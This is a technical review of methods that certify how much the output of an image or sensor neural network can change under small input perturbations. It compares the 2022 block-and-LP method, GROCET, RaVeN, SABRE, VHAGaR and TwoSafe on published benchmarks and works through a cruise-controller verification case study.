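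On CNN-B-Adv, the best versions from Zhou and colleagues verified 51.5% of images in an average of 8 to 12 seconds. Attacks showed that at most 65% could be verified, which leaves 13.5% undecided, close to Hybrid MILP's 11%. The image sets differ, and Zhou and colleagues average the time only over verified images. Even so, partial MILP no longer has a clear advantage on this network. Their comparison doesn't include the fully connected digit classifiers, where Hybrid MILP's advantage over plain α,β-CROWN was largest. According to Ladner and colleagues, α,β-CROWN also uses mixed-integer programs for smaller networks.

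Liao and colleagues expect global robustness to produce hard instances, because almost every ReLU is unstable over a whole input region. But they tested only local robustness, and SAS needs changes before it can handle distance variables. In the small network's global LP, the optimal distances are Δx1 = 0.1 and Δx2 = −0.15. These don't depend on the values in the original run, so the solver can return any original input that permits them. If it returns (0.5, 0.5), comparing each Δx with the real ReLU difference gives scores of 0.05 and 0, which correctly favour the first neuron. If it returns (0.5, −0.5), the second neuron is inactive and its real Δx is zero. The scores are then 0.05 and 0.15, so the certifier would refine the second neuron, even though doing so gains nothing.

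## Measured looseness and running time against exact solvers

Wang and colleagues tested their global method on eight networks. Exact solvers also finished on the four smallest, so the true looseness ratio is known for each of those. The exact solvers did not finish within 24 hours on a network with 64 neurons, so for that network and the three larger ones, the method can only be compared with attacks.

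### Networks and settings

Five of the networks predict cars' fuel consumption using the Auto MPG dataset. Each has two fully connected hidden layers, with 8 to 64 neurons in total, and one output. The other three classify handwritten digits from MNIST, a set of 28 × 28-pixel images. They have one to three convolutional layers, then a fully connected hidden layer and ten outputs. The paper gives results for two of the ten outputs and describes the others as similar.

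| Setting | Auto MPG | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation bound δ | 0.001 | 2/255 (two brightness levels) |
| Window length | 2 | 3 |
| Refined neurons | Half of all neurons | 30 in each layer |

All the experiments ran on one computer with a four-core 3.6 GHz processor and 16 GB of memory. The program is in Python and uses the commercial solver Gurobi for every optimization problem. Other researchers could not easily repeat the measurements. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (2024), which introduces the solver VHAGaR, leaves the method out of its comparison because the code was not available.

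The two exact competitors were a mixed-integer program (MILP) containing both copies of the network and the version of Reluplex built into Marabou. The caption of the results table swaps their labels, so the Reluplex times appear to belong to the MILP. The column symbols, the main text and the 2023 summary by Wang and colleagues all contradict the caption, so the MILP must be the faster of the two.

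The reported sizes of the MNIST networks are also inconsistent. The text gives a range of 1,472 to 7,176 hidden neurons, while the table lists 1,416, 3,872 and 5,824. The table's figures are more likely to be right because they reappear in the paper on the team's later tool.

### Small networks with known exact bounds

| Hidden neurons | Reluplex | Exact MILP | Approximation | Exact bound | Certified bound | Certified ÷ exact |
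|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 s | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.0583 | 0.0657 | 1.13 |
| 12 | 130 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s | 0.0527 | 0.0722 | 1.37 |
| 16 | 8 h | 0.8 s | 1 s | 0.0496 | 0.0653 | 1.32 |
| 32 | over 24 h | 74 s | 5 s | 0.0481 | 0.0673 | 1.40 |

The certified bounds are 13% to 40% larger than the exact ones. Splitting and relaxation both contribute, because with a window length of 2 the program for the output starts from the first hidden layer's boxes. There is only one network of each size, so the small differences between the last three ratios may be due to chance in training. Half of the neurons kept their exact encoding, which tightened the bounds but would take far too much computation in a large network.

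The exact MILP is slightly faster than the approximation up to 16 neurons, but takes about 15 times as long at 32. At 64 neurons, the approximation takes 50 seconds, while neither exact method finishes within 24 hours, which is more than 1,700 times as long. The MILP's time increases by a factor of more than 90 from 16 to 32 neurons and more than 1,000 from 32 to 64. The approximation's time increases by factors of 5 and 10 over the same steps.

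As networks grow, the approximation becomes faster than the exact solver before it becomes useful. An engineer needs only one global certificate for each trained network and can compute it before deployment, so a longer wait can be acceptable. At 32 neurons, the exact solver takes 74 seconds instead of 5 but gives a bound that is 29% smaller, so it is still the better choice. By 64 neurons, the exact solver is no longer the better choice, at least in the form that Wang and colleagues used.

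A stronger exact solver might move this point further. Wang and colleagues don't state which ranges l and u they used in the exact program. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, tighter ranges more than doubled the number of questions that a MILP solver settled. The approximation already computes such ranges, so a fairer test would pass them to the exact program.

The results also omit the bound the exact solver had proved when it reached its 24-hour limit. If that bound was below 0.0731, the approximation's result for the 64-neuron network, the exact solver would have given the tighter certificate even without finishing.

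VHAGaR's results suggest that exact methods could be improved. VHAGaR adds constraints that relate corresponding neurons in the two copies of the network, and it gives the solver a good starting solution found by an attack. It bounds a different quantity, the highest confidence at which a classifier can still be fooled. For a digit classifier with 100 neurons and perturbations of up to 0.05 per pixel, it placed this between 57% and 58% of the maximum possible confidence in about four minutes. It ran on a much more powerful server, so the times are not directly comparable.

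### Larger networks with only attack bounds

For the other four networks, Wang and colleagues ran PGD from every sample in the dataset and kept the largest output change. Where the table has two values, they are for the two reported outputs. Layer counts include the output layer.

| Dataset | Layers | Hidden neurons | Time | Attack bound | Certified bound | Certified ÷ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
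| Auto MPG | 3 | 64 | 50 s | 0.0452 | 0.0731 | 1.62 |
| MNIST | 3 | 1,416 | 4.8 h | 0.347, 0.300 | 0.578, 0.572 | 1.67, 1.91 |
| MNIST | 4 | 3,872 | 3.3 h | 0.453, 0.420 | 0.874, 0.723 | 1.93, 1.72 |
| MNIST | 5 | 5,824 | 3.5 h | 0.519, 0.407 | 1.521, 1.175 | 2.93, 2.89 |

For the largest network, these bounds show that a perturbation of two brightness levels can lower the first of the two reported class scores by at most 1.521 and raise the second by at most 1.175. The second score therefore can't overtake the first if the first leads by more than 2.696. If the attack bounds were exact, a lead of 0.926 would be enough.

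The ratios in the last column are upper limits on the true looseness, because the attack bounds may be too low. PGD can miss the worst perturbation of an image, and the dataset may not contain the worst image. The second problem could be serious, because the certificate covers every 28 × 28 image, including ones that look like random noise, while the dataset contains only digits.

In six VHAGaR tests with independent changes to every pixel, the highest confidence found by searching around 70,000 dataset images was only 37% to 53% of a value that VHAGaR showed to be attainable. These tests concern a different property, so the percentages may not apply here. But if PGD also found only half of the exact bound on the 5,824-neuron network, the certificate's true looseness for the first output would be about 1.5 instead of 2.9. Wang and colleagues don't report PGD results for the four smallest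 networks, where comparison with the known exact bounds would have shown how far the attack falls short.

A tighter certificate for the same network gives a lower limit on the looseness. The later tool by Wang and colleagues certified 0.446 for the first output of the 1,416-neuron network, so the exact bound is at most 0.446. The earlier certificate of 0.578 is therefore at least 1.30 times the exact bound, and the true ratio is between 1.30 and 1.67. For the first output of the largest network, the same calculation gives a wider range, from 1.08 to 2.93.

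### Why the running time grows slowly

The algorithm solves at most eight programs per neuron, so the number of programs grows in proportion to the size of the network. In their complexity analysis, Wang and colleagues state that the time to solve one program grows polynomially with its total number of variables and exponentially with its number of integer variables. The window length limits the total number of variables, and the cap on refined neurons limits the number of integer variables.

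Dividing the total time by eight programs per hidden neuron gives a rough average:

| Hidden neurons | Programs | Total time | Average per program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 128 | 1 s | 0.008 s |
| 32 | 256 | 5 s | 0.02 s |
| 64 | 512 | 50 s | 0.1 s |
| 1,416 | 11,328 | 4.8 h | 1.5 s |
| 3,872 | 30,976 | 3.3 h | 0.38 s |
| 5,824 | 46,592 | 3.5 h | 0.27 s |

The run on the largest network took 3.5 hours (12,600 seconds), an average of 0.27 seconds for each of 46,592 programs, including setup. The range of x follows directly from the range of y, so an efficient implementation would solve only six programs per neuron. If the 3.5 hours covered only those programs, the average would be 0.36 seconds.

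In the Auto MPG networks, the average time rises by a factor of 5 between 32 and 64 neurons. Half of the neurons were always refined in these networks, so the number of refined neurons grew with the size of the network. With that setting, the approximation's running time would eventually grow exponentially. In the MNIST networks, the limit of 30 refined neurons per layer prevents this.

Even with the limit, a program for a pre-activation can have up to 60 refined neurons when the window length is 3, because it contains two layers of ReLUs. That allows 4⁶⁰, or about 10³⁶, combinations over the two runs. The average time is 0.27 seconds only because the solver rules out almost all of these combinations early, and it might not do so on another network.

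The smallest MNIST network took the longest, so the number of neurons alone can't explain the running times. One possible reason is that a convolutional neuron depends on only a small patch of the previous layer, so its program is small, whereas a fully connected neuron depends on the entire layer. This is a guess, because the paper gives the total number of neurons but not the size of each layer.

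More processor cores could also reduce the running times. Programs for neurons in the same layer don't depend on one another's results, so a computer could solve many of them at once. Wang and colleagues list this as future work.

### Looseness in deeper networks

Among the MNIST networks, the deepest has by far the highest ratios to the attack bounds. Its depth is not the only difference. The window covers a smaller part of the network, and 30 neurons per layer are a smaller share of the total:

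| Layers | Layers outside the output's window | Share of neurons refined | Certified ÷ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 4.2% | 1.67, 1.91 |
| 4 | 1 | 2.3% | 1.93, 1.72 |
| 5 | 2 | 2.1% | 2.93, 2.89 |

The three-layer network fits entirely inside the window, so splitting adds no looseness. Its ratios must come from the relaxation and any weakness in the attack. In the four-layer network, the program for the output leaves out the first layer, but the ratios are about the same. The ratios rise sharply only when the window leaves out two layers.

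This pattern would fit a growing loss from splitting, but relaxation errors also build up from layer to layer, and the attack may have been weaker on the largest network. Separating these causes would require testing one network with several window lengths and numbers of refined neurons, but Wang and colleagues used only one combination for each dataset. They also don't report the bound from the absolute-weight formula, so the results don't show how much the hours of optimization tightened the bound.

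In the paper on the later tool, Wang and colleagues tested the 2022 method on a harder task, two classifiers of small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They used a window length of 3 and no refined neurons. The perturbation bound was 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level.

| Layers | Hidden neurons | Time | Attack bound | Certified bound | Certified ÷ attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
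| 6 | 6,352 | 5.7 h | 0.817, 0.761 | 291, 292 | 356, 384 |
| 7 | 10,816 | 31 h | 1.136, 1.074 | 1,287, 1,241 | 1,133, 1,155 |

A weak attack can't plausibly account for ratios this large. Even if PGD had found only 1% of the exact bound for the first output of the six-layer network, the certificate would still be about 3.6 times too large. The six-layer network has only 9% more neurons than the largest MNIST network, so size alone doesn't explain the difference either. The extra layer, lack of refinement, different images and different training could all contribute.

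The ratio roughly tripled from the smaller CIFAR-10 network to the larger one, which has one more layer and 70% more neurons, while the method's settings stayed the same. This agrees with the earlier argument that each additional layer can multiply the error. It also means that the ratio of less than 3 on the MNIST networks can't be assumed for other networks of similar size.

Removing the integer variables did not make these programs especially fast. With eight per neuron, they took an average of 0.4 seconds on the six-layer network and 1.3 seconds on the seven-layer one, both longer than the average on the largest MNIST network. Linear programs with many variables also take time, so capping the number of refined neurons doesn't by itself keep the running time down.

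Most later work has not repeated the test over a whole image space. Fukuda and colleagues use the same relaxation of the distances on classifiers with up to 9,518 neurons, but they only consider images in which each pixel differs from a given image by at most 12/256, so many more neurons are stable.

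## Other certifiers for a whole input region

Several later tools also certify a network over a whole region of inputs. GROCET, RaVeN and SABRE can bound how much the output changes, as the 2022 block-and-LP method does. VHAGaR and TwoSafe instead prove that a classifier's label can't change for inputs where the classifier is confident enough.

### GROCET: bound propagation on a graphics processor

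GROCET, also from 2022, is the later tool by Wang and colleagues that carries the sloping lines backward through the network instead of solving linear programs. Once only the input distances remain, the upper limit on the output distance has the form

C·Δx⁽⁰⁾ + d.

Since no input distance exceeds δ, the output can rise by at most d plus δ times the sum of the absolute values in C. GROCET finds the range [l, u] of each hidden distance in the same way. Every calculation goes all the way back to the input, so GROCET has no blocks and no losses at cuts. The published formulas for the two lines have their labels swapped, so code that copied them would use the upper line as the lower limit.

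GROCET then tightens the result by branch and bound, splitting a neuron into the cases Δy ≥ 0 and Δy ≤ 0. Each case has its own triangle, 0 ≤ Δx ≤ Δy or Δy ≤ Δx ≤ 0, whereas the unsplit relaxation encloses both triangles in one four-sided region. The split removes every point where the neuron's output changes in the opposite direction to its pre-activation, or changes by more than it. This reduces the area from (u − l)²/2 to (u² + l²)/2, a difference of −lu, which is half of the region if l = −u.

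For the small network over the whole input square with δ = 0.1, the relaxation gave a bound of 0.25, while the exact bound is 0.2. Splitting on the sign of Δy1 gives:

- If Δy1 ≥ 0, then Δx1 ≤ Δy1, the same limit as when the certifier refined this neuron, so Δy3 ≤ 0.2.
- If Δy1 ≤ 0, then Δx1 ≤ 0, so Δy3 ≤ −0.5Δy2 + 0.075 = 0.25Δa − 0.5Δb + 0.075 ≤ 0.15.

The larger of the two is 0.2, so one split makes the bound exact without any integer variables.

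The second calculation doesn't use the condition Δy1 ≤ 0 when it chooses Δa and Δb. GROCET enforces such conditions with multipliers, as β-CROWN does for a single run. When Δy1 ≤ 0, the term −βΔy1 is never negative for β ≥ 0, so adding it to the upper limit keeps the limit valid. With β = 0.25, the limit in the second case falls from 0.15 to 0.1375. GROCET searches for good multipliers by gradient descent.

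Wang and colleagues compared GROCET with the 2022 method on the same digit classifiers, with δ = 2/255. They mention only the first two networks as shared with the earlier tests, but the figures for the third also match the 2022 results. Cells with two values give the two reported outputs.

| Hidden neurons | Attack bound | 2022 method | GROCET | Time, 2022 method | Time, GROCET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
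| 1,416 | 0.347, 0.300 | 0.578, 0.572 | 0.446, 0.398 | 4.8 h | 0.3 h |
| 3,872 | 0.453, 0.420 | 0.874, 0.723 | 0.718, 0.666 | 3.3 h | 1.3 h |
| 5,824 | 0.519, 0.407 | 1.521, 1.175 | 1.412, 1.106 | 3.5 h | 2.8 h |

GROCET's bounds are tighter on all three networks, but its advantage shrinks from 23–30% on the smallest to 6–7% on the largest. The ratio of GROCET's certified bound to the attack bound rises with depth, from about 1.3 for the three-layer network to 2.7 for the five-layer one. The 2022 method showed a similar rise, which could have come from its cuts. GROCET makes no cuts, so errors in the relaxation or a weaker attack can produce such a rise without them.

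On the two classifiers of colour photographs, GROCET's bounds are still far larger than the changes that attacks found, which were about 1. The bounds are 261 for both outputs of the smaller network, and 848 and 867 for those of the larger one. GROCET took 28 hours on the larger network, compared with 31 for the 2022 method.

The user can stop GROCET at any time, because the first propagation gives a valid bound and further splits and better multipliers can only tighten it. The 2022 method reaches the output layer last, so a run that stops early has ranges for some hidden neurons but no certificate. The user could still get one by applying the absolute-weight formula to the remaining layers, though it might be very loose.

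GROCET's bound also has a gradient with respect to the network's weights, so Wang and colleagues added the bound to the training objective as a penalty. On the larger photograph classifier, this lowered the certified bounds from 848 and 867 to 55.8 and 70.0, a much larger improvement than GROCET had made over the 2022 method, but test accuracy fell from 75.6% to 69.4%. On the digit classifier with 3,872 neurons, accuracy rose by one percentage point, while one bound became slightly looser and the other slightly tighter.

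### RaVeN and SABRE: choosing what to split

Banerjee, Xu and Singh introduced RaVeN in a 2024 paper on properties that relate several runs of a network. According to Athavale and colleagues, the paper is about whether a single perturbation, added to every input in a fixed set, can make the network misclassify all of them. Fukuda and colleagues apply RaVeN to global robustness and describe how it works.

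RaVeN keeps a range for each neuron's value in each of the two runs and a third range for the difference between them. It uses the 2022 method's sloping lines and its rules for stable neurons, and adds rules for neurons that are stable in only one run. For example, if a neuron is active only in the perturbed run, Δx equals its value in that run.

These mixed cases matter when the two runs start from different regions. For global robustness, both inputs come from the same region, so a neuron has the same range in both runs, and the range of the difference between its two values is symmetric around zero. RaVeN's limits therefore match those of the 2022 relaxation before any splitting.

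SABRE (Fukuda et al., 2026) tries RaVeN first and starts branch and bound if RaVeN fails. Like GROCET, it splits on the sign of a difference. It puts both runs, their differences and the chosen signs into one linear program for each subproblem. It chooses the next split by using the program's dual to estimate how much each candidate would improve the output bound, which takes very little time per neuron.

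The tests covered 817 problems, and the task in each was to determine whether one output can change by more than a given limit. The alternative to SABRE's strategy is to split on whether one neuron is active in one run, as ordinary branch and bound does. Fukuda and colleagues tried two versions of this alternative. The first chooses neurons using one run alone, and the second also uses the differences.

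| Networks | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by splitting single neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12, 9 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 23, 27 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 6, 8 |
| Photographs | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 28, 31 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24, 23 |

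RaVeN solved 115 problems and SABRE solved another 204, leaving 498 (61%) unsolved. Splitting single neurons instead added only 93 or 98. Choosing which differences to split at random reduced SABRE's gain from 204 to 116.

SABRE is much slower than RaVeN. On the convolutional digit classifier, RaVeN took about a minute on average for the problems it solved, while SABRE took six to seven minutes. SABRE used only about 26 subproblems per problem, so each subproblem took roughly 15 seconds. Bound propagation on a graphics processor might handle many more splits in the same time, but Fukuda and colleagues did not compare SABRE with GROCET.

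The photograph classifier is the exception to SABRE's advantage, but only at the smaller δ. With δ = 1/256, SABRE added 5 problems and each version of single-neuron splitting added 16. With δ = 3/256, SABRE added 8 and the others 4 each. Fukuda and colleagues point out that this network has many more unstable neurons than the others, so each split on a difference achieves little when the differences are small. This is consistent with the relaxation, in which a split removes an area of −lu, and both l and u shrink with δ.

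Even with unlimited time, SABRE can't prove every true bound. A network with one input shows why:

output = relu(a) − relu(−a)

This equals a, so the output can't change by more than δ. Suppose a lies between −1 and 1 and rises by Δa. The first neuron's pre-activation then rises by Δa and the second's falls by Δa. The signs of both differences are now known, but the remaining limits still allow the first neuron's output to rise by the full Δa while the second's falls by the full Δa. The bound is therefore 2δ, twice the exact one, and there are no more signs to split. In a real pair of runs, the sizes of the two output changes add up to only Δa, because the neurons are never active at the same time. Detecting this requires splitting on whether a neuron is active, which SABRE doesn't do. When δ is small, the triangles for the separate runs are too wide to exclude the extra solutions. Fukuda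 and colleagues suggest combining both types of split in future work.

### VHAGaR: the highest confidence at which an attack succeeds

*Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* presents VHAGaR, which uses exact mixed-integer programming with two copies of the network. VHAGaR searches for the smallest confidence above which no permitted perturbation can change the label, where confidence is the classifier's highest score minus its next highest.

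Adding the limits on output change for the two scores also gives such a threshold. But this threshold can be much too high, because the largest changes may occur where the perturbation can't change the label. For example, suppose the lead of one class over another is a + 4·relu(a − 1), where a is the input. With δ = 0.1, the lead can change by 0.5, but only where a is above 1 and the lead is at least 1. To reverse the label, the perturbation must bring a down to zero, so a must start at 0.1 or less, where the lead is at most 0.1. VHAGaR's threshold would therefore be 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the output-change threshold. However, VHAGaR's property doesn't apply to a network that estimates a distance, because such a network has no labels.

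The relations that VHAGaR adds between corresponding neurons reduce the number of combinations to search. Suppose a perturbation of the small network can raise a but can't change b. Then y1 can only rise and y2 can only fall, so the output can only rise. The first hidden neuron can't go from active to inactive, which rules out one of the four combinations of its two 0/1 variables. The same reasoning rules out one combination for each of the other two neurons, so 27 of the network's 64 combinations remain. If a perturbation leaves all of a neuron's inputs unchanged, as often happens when only a few pixels change, the neuron's two 0/1 variables must be equal.

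VHAGaR also runs an attack that starts from up to 10,000 images with a wide range of confidences and changes both the images and the perturbations. Any successful attack gives a lower bound on the threshold. If a neuron has the same state in more than 95% of the successful attacks, the solver tries that state first.

In an ablation test, the relations provided most of the speedup. The full tool was 78.6 times as fast as a plain mixed-integer program, but only 1.7 times as fast as a version with the relations and no attack. The test included brightness changes, covered or altered patches, and shifted images, but not independent changes to every pixel, which the 2022 method handles. With such independent changes, swapping the original and perturbed images reverses any inequality between corresponding neurons, so a relation can hold over the whole region only if the two values are always equal.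 The measured speedup may therefore not apply to these perturbations.

The results for independent changes are more mixed. The table shows average lower and upper bounds on the threshold, as percentages of the highest confidence the classifier can reach. VHAGaR had a three-hour time limit for each pair of classes.

| Network | Neurons | δ | Limits on the threshold | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
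| Digits, fully connected | 100 | 0.1 | 80–81% | 0.4 |
| Digits, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 23–44% | 180 |
| Digits, convolutional | 550 | 0.1 | 49–59% | 166 |
| Clothing, convolutional | 550 | 0.05 | 30–59% | 178 |
| Digits, convolutional | 2,077 | 0.05 | 25% | 4.9 |

The largest network took about five minutes, while networks about a quarter of its size usually reached the time limit, so the number of neurons is a poor guide to how long the analysis takes. Like GROCET, VHAGaR can stop at any time and return valid limits. Over all types of perturbation, its lower and upper limits were 1.9 percentage points apart on average, compared with 154.7 points for Marabou, whose upper limits were uninformative because they were above 100%.

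### TwoSafe and confidence-based robustness

Athavale and colleagues proposed confidence-based global robustness in 2024. They measure confidence with the softmax function, which turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. A network has the property for a threshold τ if, whenever it classifies an input with a probability above τ, it gives every input within δ of that input the same label. Labels must change near the boundary between classes, and this definition allows them to do so only where the network's confidence is τ or lower.

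In 2026, Athavale and colleagues added a weaker version, which requires the labels to match only if both probabilities are above τ. Suppose a network assigns an image a 95% probability of showing a dog, and after a small change to the image, it assigns a 60% probability to a cat. With τ = 0.8, this violates the 2024 property but not the weaker one. The weaker property is enough if the system rejects predictions below 80% or refers them to a person.

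Their tool, TwoSafe, represents each run with a zonotope, in which every value is a weighted sum of terms between −1 and 1. The difficult part is describing two inputs that can be anywhere in the region but must stay close together. If both runs use the same terms, the inputs are always equal, and the method would miss every real perturbation. If the terms are independent, the method loses track of how close the inputs are. TwoSafe uses one shared term and one small separate term for each run. For the small network's input a, with δ = 0.1, this gives

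a = 0.95e₁ + 0.05e₂ and â = 0.95e₁ + 0.05e₃.

Each value covers the whole range from −1 to 1, and their difference, 0.05(e₃ − e₂), stays between −0.1 and 0.1. Athavale and colleagues prove that this construction, which they call a differential halo zonotope, covers exactly the permitted pairs. TwoSafe then passes three zonotopes through the network together, one for each run and one for the difference.

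At the output, TwoSafe replaces the softmax condition with a linear one. If the top class has a probability above τ, each other class has less than 1 − τ, so the top score leads every other score by more than ln(τ/(1 − τ)). For τ = 0.9, this is about 2.2. With five classes, a lead of 2.2 over each of the others guarantees a probability of only 69%, so the linear condition also includes some inputs whose top probability is below τ, but the result is still sound. For each pair of different classes, a linear program then checks whether one run could favour the first class while the other favours the second, both with the required lead.

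If the check fails, TwoSafe halves the range of one of the terms and tries again on each half. For example, if it splits e₁ at zero, a ranges from −1 to 0.05 in one half and from −0.05 to 1 in the other. The overlap covers pairs with one input on each side of the middle. Cutting the input region itself into two separate parts would miss these pairs.

The tests compared TwoSafe with the 2024 method, with a limit of two hours per problem:

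| Network | ReLUs | δ | τ | 2024 property | Weaker property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particle classification | 80 | 0.001 | 0.8 | Timeout | Proved in 58 s |
| Particle classification | 80 | 0.001 | 0.9 | Proved in 0.7 s | Proved in 38 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 0.001 | 0.7 | Proved in 6,742 s | Proved in 6,355 s |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 300 | 0.001 | 0.99 | Proved in 182 s | Proved in 146 s |
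| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | Proved in 1.4 s | Proved in 11 s |
| Activity recognition | 500 | 0.01 | 0.9 | Timeout | Proved in 11 s |

The 2024 method proved none of these cases. It ran out of time or memory, or reported false violations. The largest network its developers had tested it on had 15 ReLUs, so Athavale and colleagues are right that TwoSafe handles networks at least ten times larger than the previous method for this property did.

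The results for two of the networks need qualification. TwoSafe covered the full ranges of the activity-recognition network's 561 inputs, but the network's developers trained it with a penalty on large weights, which is known to make verification easier. For the collision-avoidance network, TwoSafe found no input that reaches the required confidence. If there is none, the property holds trivially and the certificate is useless. That test also covered only part of the network's input range.

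### Which comparisons are fair

The fairest comparisons use the same property, networks and region. GROCET's bounds can be compared fairly with those of the 2022 method, but the running times cannot, because GROCET ran on a graphics processor and the 2022 method on a four-core processor. SABRE, RaVeN and single-neuron splitting can also be compared fairly, since they all ran on the same problems with the same time limits. VHAGaR and Marabou computed the same thresholds, but Marabou was not designed for this task. It returns only yes or no, so finding each threshold took repeated guesses.

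The sizes of the largest networks can't be used to rank the tools:

| Tool | Property | Largest network | Input region for that network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 method | Output change | 10,816 neurons | Every image |
| GROCET | Output change | 10,816 neurons | Every image |
| RaVeN and SABRE, as tested by Fukuda and colleagues | Output change | 9,518 neurons | Images within at most 12/256 of a given one |
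| VHAGaR | Label, above a score lead | 2,077 neurons | Every image |
| TwoSafe | Label, above a probability | 500 ReLUs | Full range of all sensors |

For some networks in the first two rows, the bound is hundreds of times larger than any change an attack found. SABRE's network is almost as large, but its input region is far smaller.

Certificates for different properties can still be compared if one implies the other. For the digit classifier with 5,824 neurons, the 2022 bounds guarantee that no perturbation of two brightness levels can reverse a lead of more than 2.696 by the first class over the second. If the network's scores go straight into a softmax, the first class has such a lead whenever its probability is above 94%, so no such perturbation can switch the image to the second class. With GROCET's bounds, the threshold is 93%.

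Violating the weaker property requires one class to lead by ln(τ/(1 − τ)) in one run and trail by the same amount in the other, so the lead must change by twice that amount. The 2022 bounds therefore rule out a switch between these two classes above 79% confidence. This network has more than ten times as many neurons as the largest one in TwoSafe's tests. The published bounds cover only two of the network's ten classes, so a full confidence-based certificate would also need bounds for the other eight.

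## Using a loose bound to verify a cruise controller

An engineer may only need to know whether a bound is below some limit, not its looseness ratio. Wang and colleagues' 2022 paper includes a case study that derives such a limit from a cruise controller, which has to keep a car at a safe distance from the car ahead.

The study uses Webots, a robot simulator. Ten times a second, a camera takes a colour image of 24 × 48 pixels, and a network with three convolutional and two fully connected layers estimates the distance to the car ahead. The controller sets the acceleration from this estimate and the car's own speed. The car is safe while the distance stays between 0.5 and 1.9 and its own speed stays between 0.1 and 0.7. The speed of the car ahead varies between 0.2 and 0.6. The paper gives no units, but the values would make sense for small robots if lengths are in metres.

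### From pixels to the controller

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, had proposed treating a global robustness bound as a limit on the error in the controller's input. The 2022 study applies this idea as follows:

1. A perturbation changes each pixel by at most 2/255.
2. The network's estimate therefore changes by at most 0.0568, according to the certificate from the block-and-relaxation method.
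3. On an unperturbed image, the estimate differs from the true distance by at most 0.0730.
4. The total error is therefore at most 0.0568 + 0.0730 = 0.1298.
5. The controller keeps the car safe for any error up to 0.14.

If the true distance is 1.2, for example, the estimate could be 1.273 on the original image and 1.3298 on the perturbed one. The two errors add up to this much only if they reach their limits on the same image and in the same direction.

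### Control invariant sets

A car that is safe now may not be safe a moment later. Suppose the distance to the car ahead is 0.5, the car's speed is 0.7 and the car ahead is moving at 0.2. All these values are permitted, but the distance is shrinking by 0.5 per second. A tenth of a second later the distance is about 0.45, even though the controller has started to brake.

The proof therefore needs a control invariant set, which is a set of states (here pairs of distance and speed) that the car never leaves once inside, under any permitted disturbance. If the whole set lies within the safe limits, a car that starts in it stays safe indefinitely. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Opportunistic Intermittent Control with Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems*, used such sets to decide when a cruise controller could safely skip a step, and the 2022 study follows their method. *Learning-Based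 Risk-Averse Model Predictive Control for Adaptive Cruise Control* (2020) distinguishes a control invariant set in the strict sense, which requires only that some control input keeps the state inside, from a robust positively invariant set, which requires one given controller to do so. The cruise-control proof needs the second kind.

Let p be the distance minus 1.2, q the car's speed minus 0.4, and r the speed of the car ahead minus 0.4. If e is the error in the estimated distance, the controller's acceleration is

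u = 0.3617(p + e) − 0.8582q,

and after each tenth of a second

- the new p is p − 0.1q − 0.005u + 0.1r, plus a modelling error of at most 0.0005
- the new q is q + 0.1u, plus a modelling error of at most 0.00003

The published equation multiplies the speed of the car ahead by 1 instead of 0.1. This must be a misprint, because the car would then cover a full second's distance in a tenth of a second.

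These equations are linear, so the effects of separate disturbances add up. Each disturbance shifts the distance and speed, and the controller gradually corrects the shift. Adding the largest shifts that all past disturbances could still be causing gives the furthest the car can drift. Huang and colleagues compute an invariant set in this way:

α(W ⊕ MW ⊕ M²W ⊕ … ⊕ MⁿW)

W is the set of disturbances possible in one step, and the matrix M describes how a shift in the controlled car carries over from one step to the next. The symbol ⊕ means adding every element of one set to every element of the other, and the factor α makes up for stopping after n steps.

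With the published constants and the corrected factor of 0.1, the sums are:

| Source | Largest effect on distance | Largest effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the car ahead | 0.535 | 0.217 |
| Modelling errors | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Distance estimate, error up to 0.1298 | 0.141 | 0.075 |
| Total | 0.690 | 0.298 |
| Permitted | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Both totals are within the limits, so an invariant set exists and the proof succeeds.

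### How loose the certificate could have been

With a tolerance of 0.14 and a model error of 0.0730, the certified bound could be as large as 0.0670, which is 18% more than the actual bound of 0.0568. An exact solver would give a bound no larger than 0.0568, but the verdict would be the same, so the extra computation is unnecessary.

The study reports neither an exact bound nor an attack bound for this network, so its looseness ratio is unknown. If the ratio were 1.40, the highest among the small networks with known exact bounds, the exact bound would be about 0.041. Any certificate up to 1.65 times that bound would then be good enough.

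However, the tolerance of 0.14 seems slightly too high. With an error of 0.14, the total effect on speed in the table is 0.304, which exceeds the limit of 0.3. The largest error that keeps both totals within their limits is about 0.133. The certified bound could then be at most 0.060, only 5% above the actual one. Leaving out the modelling errors would raise the tolerance to 0.143, which may explain the published figure. The car is still safe under the stated premises, because 0.1298 is below 0.133, but the margin is much smaller than the paper suggests.

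### Which premises are proved

The proof of the 0.0568 limit covers only images in which each pixel lies between its own lower and upper bounds. An image taken in very different lighting could fall outside those bounds.

The limit of 0.0730 on the model error has weaker support, because it is only the largest error in a dataset. The network was trained on 100,000 images, and if the limit was measured on those same images, errors on new images are likely to be larger. Even if the limit came from 100,000 new images, the chance that the next image from the same distribution exceeds it could be as high as 1 in 100,001. At ten images a second, that would happen about once every 2.8 hours. The proof would no longer apply when such an error occurred, though the car would not necessarily be unsafe.

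The 2021 paper calls bounding this kind of error "in general very challenging". A proof would need a mathematical description of every image that could show a car five metres ahead, including the car's appearance, the weather and other objects on the road (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*).

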